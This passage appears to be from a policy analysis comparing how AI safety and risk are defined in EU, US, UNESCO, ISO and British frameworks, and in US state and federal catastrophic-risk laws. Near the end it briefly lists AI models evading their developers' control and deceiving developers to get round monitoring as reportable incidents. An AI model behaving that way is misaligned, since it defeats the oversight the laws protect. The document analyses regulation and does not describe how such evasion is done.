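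The amendment also affects people who work with machines, because it took machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record that could establish the cause. They object that manufacturers may rely on technical standards in the meantime, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

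The delay itself is less of a loss than it may seem, because the duties for AI systems embedded as safety components in other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Forklift drivers will be worse off than people who use lifts only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements. Ståhl and Romani also warn that narrowing "safety component" any further could push AI-supported braking, which plainly fits the present definition, out of the high-risk category.

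### Ecosystems and animals in two broader texts

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, gives the environment much more prominence. Under its safety and security principle, those involved should avoid and address unwanted harms throughout a system's life cycle to ensure "human, environmental and ecosystem safety and security". The flourishing of the environment and ecosystems is also one of the Recommendation's four basic values, alongside human rights, diversity and peaceful societies.

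UNESCO justifies this value partly by human need, describing ecosystems as necessary for humanity and "other living beings" to enjoy the benefits of AI. This counts animals among the beneficiaries, but the safety principle still protects ecosystems rather than individual animals. The Recommendation is not legally binding on states, so its list, though wider than the EU's, has weaker enforcement.

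The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further on animals. Providers of the most capable models can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, the Act's term for certain large-scale risks. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter includes risks to the environment and to "non-human welfare" among its examples for providers to consider. "Non-human welfare" could cover a model whose advice to farmers worsens the suffering of livestock without damaging property or an ecosystem.

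Animals appear among the examples but do not get the same protection as people. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Harm to the environment or to animals needs a full assessment only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model. A provider may reasonably conclude that bad farming advice is not a systemic risk.

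### Damage by a system and the resources it uses

An AI system can harm the environment through its behaviour, as when a faulty controller releases sewage into a river. It can also cause harm when it works correctly, because building and running it uses electricity, water, minerals and land. Engineers can prevent the sewage release by correcting the controller, but this does not address the harm from the power station that supplies it.

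The main frameworks treat these two kinds of damage differently:

| Framework | Damage from a system's behaviour | Resources for building and running it |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Risk Management Framework | Part of the definition of "safe" | A separate item asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and managing models |
| EU AI Act | Covered by Article 1 and by serious incidents, but not by "safety component" | Most providers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy use |
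| EU code of practice | An example of a risk to consider | A documentation form asks for energy use |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Part of the safety principle | Calls for assessing carbon footprint, energy use and the extraction of raw materials |

NIST's definition fits resource use badly. Training consumes electricity before the finished system exists, so it is awkward to say that the system "led to" the consumption. One system's emissions also rarely endanger the environment on their own. A data centre that draws its usual power is not malfunctioning, so it falls outside the EU's definition of a serious incident. The OECD's definition of an incident, however, extends to development, so it might cover a training project that drained a town's reservoir.

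Published measurements show why the size of this footprint is hard to state in one number. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. A billion such prompts a day would use

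1,000,000,000 × 0.24 Wh = 240 megawatt-hours a day,

which is a steady load of 10 megawatts. They would also use 260 cubic metres of water a day, about a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool.

The French developer Mistral AI published much higher figures for its model Mistral Large 2 in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). It estimated that a response of about a page used 45 millilitres of water and caused emissions equivalent to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide. Training the model and running it for 18 months used 281,000 cubic metres of water and caused emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

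Mistral's water figure per response is more than 170 times Google's, but the two are not directly comparable. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, while Mistral's life-cycle assessment had a wider scope. The responses also differed in length, and Google's median leaves out the effect of unusually demanding requests. Neither figure is a good guide to the water use of an AI agent that works on a task for hours.

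The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. That total covers everything data centres do, including video streaming and online banking, so it is an upper limit on the electricity AI used in them.

People disagree about whether harm from AI's resource use belongs under "AI safety". If exhaust from a gas turbine that powers a chatbot makes people living nearby ill, that is a harm to health on any definition. Leaving resource use out of AI safety lets a company call its product safe even though running it damages those people's lungs. But the exhaust would be the same if the turbine powered a steelworks. This suggests that the problem belongs to energy and pollution policy, which already has permits, inspectors and limits on emissions.

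Including resource use in the definition of safety would also make some safety measures count against safety. For example, using a second model to check the first one's answers for dangerous advice takes extra electricity. If that electricity counts against safety, a developer could switch off the checker and report an improvement. If an assessor records resource use separately, they can still object to waste, but the developer can't report removing the checker as a safety gain.

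### The instruction to remove climate change

The US framework's treatment of the environment became a political question in 2025. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July, the White House directed NIST to revise the framework and eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On the web page for the framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), NIST now reports this instruction above the original text and states that a revision is in progress.

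Taken literally, the instruction does not change the definition of safety, which refers to "the environment" and so covers polluted rivers and burnt forests as well as the climate. NIST could delete every reference to climate change and the definition would still include all four protected things. The separate item on the environmental impact of training models is more likely to be affected, since carbon emissions are one of the main impacts it covers. The part of the instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion concerns fairness, which NIST had already treated as separate from safety.

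On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the revision, called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, uses the term for the agency's work on AI in general and gives examples from health, cars and manufacturing, so the new name does not limit the framework to machines that outperform people. The draft is open to change, so what the final definition will protect is not yet settled.

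### Three meanings of "prioritise"

A list of protected things does not determine what to do when protecting one of them harms another. Frameworks often address such conflicts by advising organisations to "prioritise" human safety, but that word can mean at least three things: dealing with threats to people before other problems, giving injuries more weight than other losses, or never accepting an injury for any other benefit.

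Suppose a warehouse owner can afford only one repair. Repair A would prevent one serious injury every 40 years, or 0.025 a year. Repair B would stop a fault that ruins 100 pallets of goods a year.

If priority means *order of attention*, the owner investigates the injury risk first. The owner may still choose Repair B afterwards, perhaps because a painted line on the floor would prevent most of the injuries at almost no cost.

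If priority is about *weight*, the owner compares the two losses on one scale. Let w be the number of ruined pallets that are as bad as one serious injury. Repair A is better when

0.025 × w > 100,

that is, when w is more than 4,000. An owner who sets w at 1,000 gives an injury a thousand times the weight of a pallet and still chooses Repair B.

If the owner may *never trade away* human safety, they must choose Repair A however many pallets are at stake. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This means no amount of goods can outweigh a person's injury. But the rule also requires preventing a one-in-a-billion chance of injury rather than saving a forest, which few people would accept. And it doesn't help when both options threaten people.

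NIST calls for "the most urgent prioritization" and the most careful management of safety risks that could kill or seriously injure someone. This rule is mainly about attention and effort. It requires the warehouse owner to look at the injury risk first and study it most carefully, but it sets no value for w and does not forbid Repair B. NIST's general advice is to balance conflicting characteristics according to context, which would make little sense if safety always took precedence. Risks of minor injury, a burnt warehouse or a poisoned river are also safety risks under the definition, but NIST does not give them the highest priority.

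UNESCO's Recommendation uses more than one meaning of protection. It advises against using AI where the negative impacts on the environment would be disproportionate, which requires weighing those impacts against the benefits. It comes closer to a fixed limit where lives are at stake, advising that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. But that limit only concerns who decides, so a human decision-maker may still accept a risk to life for the sake of something else.

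The EU's July 2026 amendment lets the European Commission relax some of the AI Act's requirements for products that other EU laws already regulate, provided that those laws protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The change must not reduce the overall level of protection, so simpler paperwork cannot justify a less safe lift, for example. This condition is stricter than a rule about attention but weaker than lexical priority, since it preserves an existing level of protection without requiring the highest one possible. The list again omits the environment, which the condition covers only to the extent that environmental protection counts as a fundamental right.

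## Mitigating risk: probability, severity and the level that counts as safe

A definition based on risk includes a procedure for deciding how much protection is enough, which a list of protected people and things does not. For AI, most of the difficulty is in estimating the risk and choosing the tolerable level.

### The procedure in Guide 51

ISO/IEC set out five steps, which an assessor repeats for every hazard. An imaginary hospital program that suggests drug doses can illustrate them. All its figures are invented.

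First, the assessor identifies who will use the program and who else it affects. Doctors and nurses use it, but patients bear the consequences, and some are newborn or unconscious. ISO/IEC draw particular attention to vulnerable consumers, who are at greater risk because of their age, literacy, health or lack of access to safety information.

The second step covers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The supplier may intend the program for adults only, with a doctor checking every suggestion. But on a busy night, a nurse may use it for a child, or a tired doctor may approve a dose without checking it.

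The assessor then looks for hazards at every stage of the program's life, from installation to disposal. An obvious one is a dose ten times too high. Less obviously, an update might change the units from milligrams to micrograms, or a technician might connect the program to the wrong patient records.

In the fourth step, the assessor estimates the risk from each hazard and decides whether it exceeds the tolerable level. The estimate must account for different groups, since a dose that makes an adult sick may kill a child. ISO/IEC allow comparison with similar products, so the hospital could use the error rate of its existing dosing charts as a guide.

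If the risk is too high, the fifth step is to reduce it and assess it again. Reassessment is necessary partly because a measure against one hazard can create another. For example, a program that blocks every unusual dose may delay treatment in an emergency.

Either the committee that writes a standard or the manufacturer that applies it can assess the risk. A committee can do this for a product with well-known hazards, such as a ladder, but for a general-purpose AI model the developer does much of the work and has a commercial interest in the result.

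### Safe design, guards and warnings

To reduce risk, Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Safe design could prevent the dosing program from suggesting more than twice the correct dose for the patient. A guard could be a separate program that checks each suggestion and blocks implausible ones. Information could be a notice that nobody has tested the dosing program on children.

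A chatbot developer who wants to avoid helping people build weapons can similarly leave dangerous technical material out of the training data, add a filter that screens the model's answers, or publish terms of use that forbid such requests.

ISO/IEC base the ranking on experience. Protection built into a product is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. This reasoning applies strongly to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter, but restoring the missing knowledge takes further work.

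Information must not replace safe design or guards. If a developer could reasonably have prevented an error through either of these, a warning under the chat window that the model makes mistakes is not enough.

### How one measure changes the risk

Suppose the dosing program makes 100,000 suggestions a year, and one in 10,000 is ten times too high. Staff catch nine of these ten errors, so one patient a year receives an overdose. One in five such overdoses is fatal, which gives 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.

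The supplier now limits every suggestion to twice the correct dose. The ten errors become double doses, which kill only one patient in 100. But a double dose looks more plausible than a tenfold one, so staff catch only half of the errors, and five patients a year now receive an overdose. A separate checking program that stops four in five of these overdoses would bring the number back to one.

| Measures in place | Overdoses a year | Proportion that are fatal | Deaths a year |
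|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |
| Dose limit | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
| Dose limit and separate check | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

The dose limit alone makes an overdose five times as probable but a twentieth as likely to kill, so deaths fall by three-quarters while non-fatal overdoses increase. Whether this lowers the risk depends on how the hospital combines probability with severity. The last row gives the residual risk after both measures.

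### Three definitions of risk

The EU AI Act's definition of risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, is almost identical to Guide 51's "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US AI Risk Management Framework, instead describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad.

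One difference is what the probability refers to. Without safeguards, the dosing program suggests a tenfold dose ten times a year, but only one patient a year receives it. An assessor who combines the frequency of the event, the suggestion, with its worst consequence gets ten deaths a year instead of 0.2. NIST's wording does not require this mistake but makes it more likely, because the assessor has to remember that most such events cause no harm.

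The definitions also cover different harms. Guide 51 includes only damage to health, property and the environment, whereas NIST's framework includes threats to civil liberties and the EU's risk management rules include risks to fundamental rights.

### Two risks with the same expected deaths

Suppose one activity has a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing ten people. Another has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for both:

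- 1/10 × 10 = 1 expected death a year
- 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

Over a century, the first activity would cause about ten accidents and 100 deaths, while the second would most likely cause no accidents but would carry about a 1-in-10,000 chance of at least one catastrophe.

None of the three definitions requires multiplication. "Combination" and "composite measure" allow other methods, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list several, including two from finance. *Value at risk* is the loss that a chosen percentage of years will not exceed. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss across the worst years. With the cut-off at the worst 1 per cent of years, the results are:

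| Measure | 1-in-10 chance of 10 deaths | 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths that 99 per cent of years do not exceed | 10 | 0 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1 per cent of years | 10 | 100 |

The first measure ranks the activities equally, the second makes the frequent accident look worse, and the third makes the catastrophe look worse. A regulator who asks only for "the risk" leaves the choice of measure to whoever does the calculation. ISO/IEC avoid part of this problem by using tolerable risk to set acceptable levels of both probability and severity, which cannot be done with a single number obtained by multiplying the two.

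A regulator could also give large accidents extra weight. One simple formula is

score = p × Nᵃ,

where p is the yearly probability, N is the number of deaths and a expresses how much extra weight large accidents get. If a is 1, the formula gives expected deaths. If a is 1.5, the first activity scores about 3 and the second scores 1,000.

Giving extra weight to catastrophes can lead to more deaths on average. Suppose a regulator can afford either to halve the probability of the smaller accident, which saves 0.5 expected lives a year, or to cut the probability of the catastrophe by 40 per cent, which saves 0.4. The second option has the better weighted score, but choosing it leads to one more expected death every ten years.

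A million deaths would overwhelm hospitals and government, which would lead to more deaths. Those further deaths belong in N, and once the assessor has counted them, multiplication already accounts for them. Extra weight therefore needs a justification other than these further deaths, such as the belief that losing a whole city is worse than losing the same number of people in separate accidents.

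A regulator who regards the two risks as equally bad may still treat them differently. Inspectors can tighten the rules after each of the frequent accidents, but they cannot learn about the catastrophe in this way. For the catastrophe, they therefore have more reason to demand evidence before the activity starts or to limit how many people it can affect.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU requires this procedure by law for high-risk AI systems. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to run a risk management process throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add what they learn from monitoring the system after release. Much as in Guide 51, providers must first reduce risk through design, then control the risks that design cannot eliminate,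 then provide information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they defined in advance.

The article requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It requires both tests because small risks add up. A system with 20 independent hazards, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury in a year, has about a 2 per cent chance of causing at least one injury that year. A provider also can't offset an unacceptable risk from one hazard with a very low risk from another.

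The article does not set an acceptable level of risk or name who judges it, so the provider has to decide initially. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, points out that the law has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects regulators and standards bodies to work out acceptable levels over time. Even the unit of measurement for these harms is uncertain. An assessor can count overdoses, but it is much less clear how much discrimination would be tolerable, or whether any would be.

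Another paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This seems fair, since providers cannot control everything that happens in a hospital. But if doctors who rely on the dosing program gradually lose the ability to calculate doses themselves, and no change to the program would prevent this, a literal reading oddly leaves that risk outside the acceptability test.

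Most of this does not apply yet. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, have to comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulators often use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It divides risks into three bands. No benefit can justify a risk in the top band, while risks in the bottom band are so low that nobody needs to do more about them. An organisation may accept a risk in the middle band only if it has taken every reasonably practicable step to reduce it.

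Under ALARP, a step counts as reasonably practicable unless its cost is disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In the hospital, the separate check prevents 0.04 deaths a year, or 0.4 over ten years. Suppose society is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death. Counting only deaths, the check is worth £800,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at any higher price. If "disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the hospital has to buy the check at any price up to £2.4 million. ALARP deliberately favours safety, but somebody has to choose the multiple.

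Teichmann interprets the EU AI Act in the same way. Banned practices are in the top band, minimal-risk systems are in the bottom band, and providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This interpretation is plausible, but Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which sets no limit on cost, but it covers only risks that they can "reasonably" reduce. Courts may have to reconcile the two terms.

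Like Guide 51's tolerable level, ALARP becomes more demanding as technology improves. Its disadvantage is that regulators have to judge each case separately. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe how British nuclear operators submit a "safety case" listing the hazards and arguing that reducing the risk further would cost too much. The regulator needs enough expertise to challenge that argument.

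### Numerical limits in other industries

Some regulators set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report the aviation and British nuclear limits in this table, and Behrens and Özcan report the others.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year |
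| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor a year |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor a year |
| British nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

At the aviation limit, an airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year would expect one such failure every 2,500 years. The US nuclear limits also reflect severity, since the more dangerous event has to be 100 times rarer.

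Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to prove that they meet it. In AI, they found that companies mainly govern themselves. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends the same division of labour for AI. Regulators would set the tolerable level of risk through a democratically legitimate process, and developers would turn it into technical targets.

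### What AI developers use instead

NIST's framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. But if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the framework calls for development and deployment to stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do. A developer might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. But risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and which defences exist. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect this context, which makes it hard to judge how strong the safeguards need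 to be.

Food regulators also use a substitute for risk when they limit pesticide residues, but toxicologists can study how harm rises with the dose. Nobody has established a comparable relationship between an AI model's test score and the number of people it will harm.

Published safety policies are often vague about what level of risk counts as safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives every developer it assessed a score below 25 per cent for defining risk tolerance, because their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Researchers' definitions can be vague too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights and several other things, but does not specify how probable the harm must be. Under Guide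 51, the risk of a severe harm can be tolerable if the harm is improbable enough, as with plane crashes.

Some developers measure *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. This is easier than estimating absolute risk, but the baseline can move. If each new model may be 10 per cent riskier than its predecessor, the tenth new model could carry about 2.6 times the original risk, even though every model passed its test. European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues warn that inconsistent baselines could let the total risk from AI rise unnoticed.

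The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin. If a developer believes that a model becomes too dangerous at a score of 80 on a test, it should act at a lower score, because the test may have missed some abilities and the safeguards may fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out.

The code also requires each provider to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Assigning these roles should stop employees from assuming that somebody else is in charge, but it doesn't give the public a say in how much risk the provider takes.

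### The British committee's complaint

In November 2026 a committee of British MPs objected to letting companies decide the level of risk that counts as safe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

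Several of the other gaps are harder to close without filling the first, the lack of a threshold. The committee wants developers to provide safety evidence before they release a model, and wants the government to be able to restrict or halt deployment. Without a threshold, a regulator has nothing to compare the evidence with, and a company ordered to stop can reply that its own threshold allowed the release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and the committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

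A threshold would not be enough either. If the government announced a maximum of one catastrophic accident in a million years, it would still need the power to inspect models and a credible way to estimate such a small probability. This is one reason the committee's list includes access to models and independent verification of safety claims.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out new principles for AI safety. The committee's chair wrote that the report already contained many of them (Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

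### When nobody knows the probability

The usual objection to defining AI safety in terms of risk is that nobody can supply the probabilities. Rough notes that people still disagree about how likely the risks from AI are. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, distinguish risk, which people can estimate, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate the probability, the severity or both. For example, testers may know that a model can help with certain cyber attacks without knowing how many more attacks will follow across an economy.

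The problem is worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose an assessor calculates a yearly probability of one in a million but admits a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The average probability is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000,

which is 11 times the original estimate. Nearly all of the estimated risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, and further refinement of the original calculation would barely change it.

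Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the probability of accidents they have rarely or never seen, which they do by breaking an accident into steps. If each of two safety pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. Researchers are trying similar methods for AI, for instance by splitting a cyber attack into stages and estimating how much a model helps with each.

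This reply only partly works. Unlike a pump failure, an attack is a deliberate attempt to get around safety measures, so past success rates may not predict future ones. It is also doubtful that the measures fail independently. If a chatbot's training and its filter each stop 999 harmful requests in 1,000, one cleverly worded request may still get past both.

Régis and colleagues describe another approach, which is to make society less vulnerable. A hospital that keeps paper records and can run without its network will suffer less from a cyber attack, however probable the attack is. Such measures reduce severity without requiring a precise forecast. But deciding whether to protect the hospital or the water supply first still requires at least a rough idea of what is likely to happen.

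Ziosi and colleagues mention a method from climate planning for dealing with this choice. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that performs acceptably in most of them. The method uses a list of futures instead of a single probability, so the result depends on which futures the planners include.

### When nobody has identified the hazard

Because an assessor can't estimate the risk from an unrecognised hazard, engineers use structured methods to search for hazards. In one method, a team takes each function of a system and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For the dosing program, the team would consider a missing dose, an overdose and an underdose. The team looks for deviations from a correct output, so the method suits a dosing program better than a chatbot that people use for almost anything. Another method starts from a harm and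 works backwards to its possible causes. This avoids the need for a list of functions, but someone must first think of the harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave most developers scores close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their published policies concentrate on fixed categories such as cyber attacks and weapons.

Monitoring after release can reveal hazards that the search missed, and Article 9 requires providers to use the data it produces. Monitoring works well for frequent, minor harms. If the dosing program handles one rare drug badly, a few reports of mild side effects may be enough to find the fault. But monitoring is a poor defence against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens. A gradual release helps if that harm grows with the number of users, though it doesn't help if a single user can cause it.

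### When some people bear the risk and others benefit

Suppose that 2 per cent of the dosing program's 100,000 suggestions are for children, and that the one remaining overdose a year always affects a child. A hospital that looks only at the average risk of one overdose per 100,000 suggestions would miss that the risk for children is one in 2,000, or 50 times as high.

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that this kind of omission is common. In their view, what people present as objective risk results from choices about what to name, measure and address. They object to treating risk as a property of the model alone because this favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

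The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the British example of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Such a system may save a prison service time, but its mistakes harm prisoners, who cannot choose another prison. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent the harm.

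Defenders of the risk-based approach can reply that it already allows for differences between groups. Guide 51 requires assessors to consider different groups of users, and Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. A regulator could also set a maximum risk for the most exposed group. If the hospital had to keep overdoses below one per 100,000 suggestions for every group, it would have to improve the program for children or stop using it for them.

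Capping the risk to each group does not help people whose risk is small but who get nothing in return. The Joint Committee addresses this by placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, which gives developers a reason to reduce the risk. Ziosi and colleagues also cite proposals for panels that would involve the public in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. A prisoner on such a panel could object to the profiling system even if its error rate met every numerical limit.

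## Definitions limited to catastrophic harm

Laws for frontier models set a minimum severity of harm and apply mainly to risks of harm above it. They mostly do not specify how much risk is tolerable. Under such a definition, AI safety means preventing catastrophes, and smaller harms are left to other laws.

### One definition in three states

California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026.

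The three laws define *catastrophic risk* almost identically as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model behaves in one of the ways the laws list.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
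|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the model must do (any one) | Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human; evade its developer's or user's control | Same | Same |
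| Exclusions | Information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

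These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

An incident meets the definition only if both the size of the harm and the model's behaviour qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists casualties, help with weapons, crime without human supervision and loss of control as if any one of them were enough, so this is easy to miss. It also gives the threshold as "50 or more" casualties, but the definition requires more than 50.

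Suppose a frontier model miscalculates drug doses across a hospital chain one night and 60 patients die. The risk of this accident is not catastrophic under any of the three laws, although the death toll is above the threshold, because a miscalculation isn't murder or assault, nobody was making a weapon, and the model did not evade anyone's control. A $2 billion cyberattack also falls outside the definition if criminals direct the model at every step and neither they nor its developer loses control of it.

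The laws count both tangible and intangible property, so the theft of valuable trade secrets could reach the $1 billion threshold without any physical damage. New York's law excludes falls in share value. None of the definitions mentions rights or the environment, so a poisoned river counts only if it seriously injures people or reduces the value of someone's property.

The exclusion for public information resembles the marginal-risk approach because both leave out what people could have found without the model. But its baseline is stricter than the one many developers use. The information has to be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same instructions.

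The laws define exactly how severe a catastrophe must be, but leave the required probability to judgement. "Material" presumably excludes far-fetched possibilities, but one developer might apply it to a one-in-1,000 chance, while another might require at least one in 20.

### Incidents with a lower threshold

The same laws also define a *critical safety incident*, which developers have to report to the state. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises is one kind. The others need far fewer casualties:

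- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

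A loss of control that causes one broken arm is therefore reportable, and deception may be reportable even when nobody is hurt. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### Two federal proposals

In October 2026, news outlets described a federal bill drafted by Anthropic as using the same figures. The company had circulated the confidential draft to lawmakers, but it was not before Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's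 control.

In California the figures determine which risks a developer has to plan for and disclose, whereas in Anthropic's draft they would determine when the government could block a model. The word "imminent" makes the draft's test harder to meet. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in two years could belong in a Californian risk assessment without giving federal officials grounds to block it.

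Congress already had another bill to consider, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its sponsors included Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, gives the bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill sets a lower threshold for reporting than the states do, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

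The bills also differ on when the government must justify a restriction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything.

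Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

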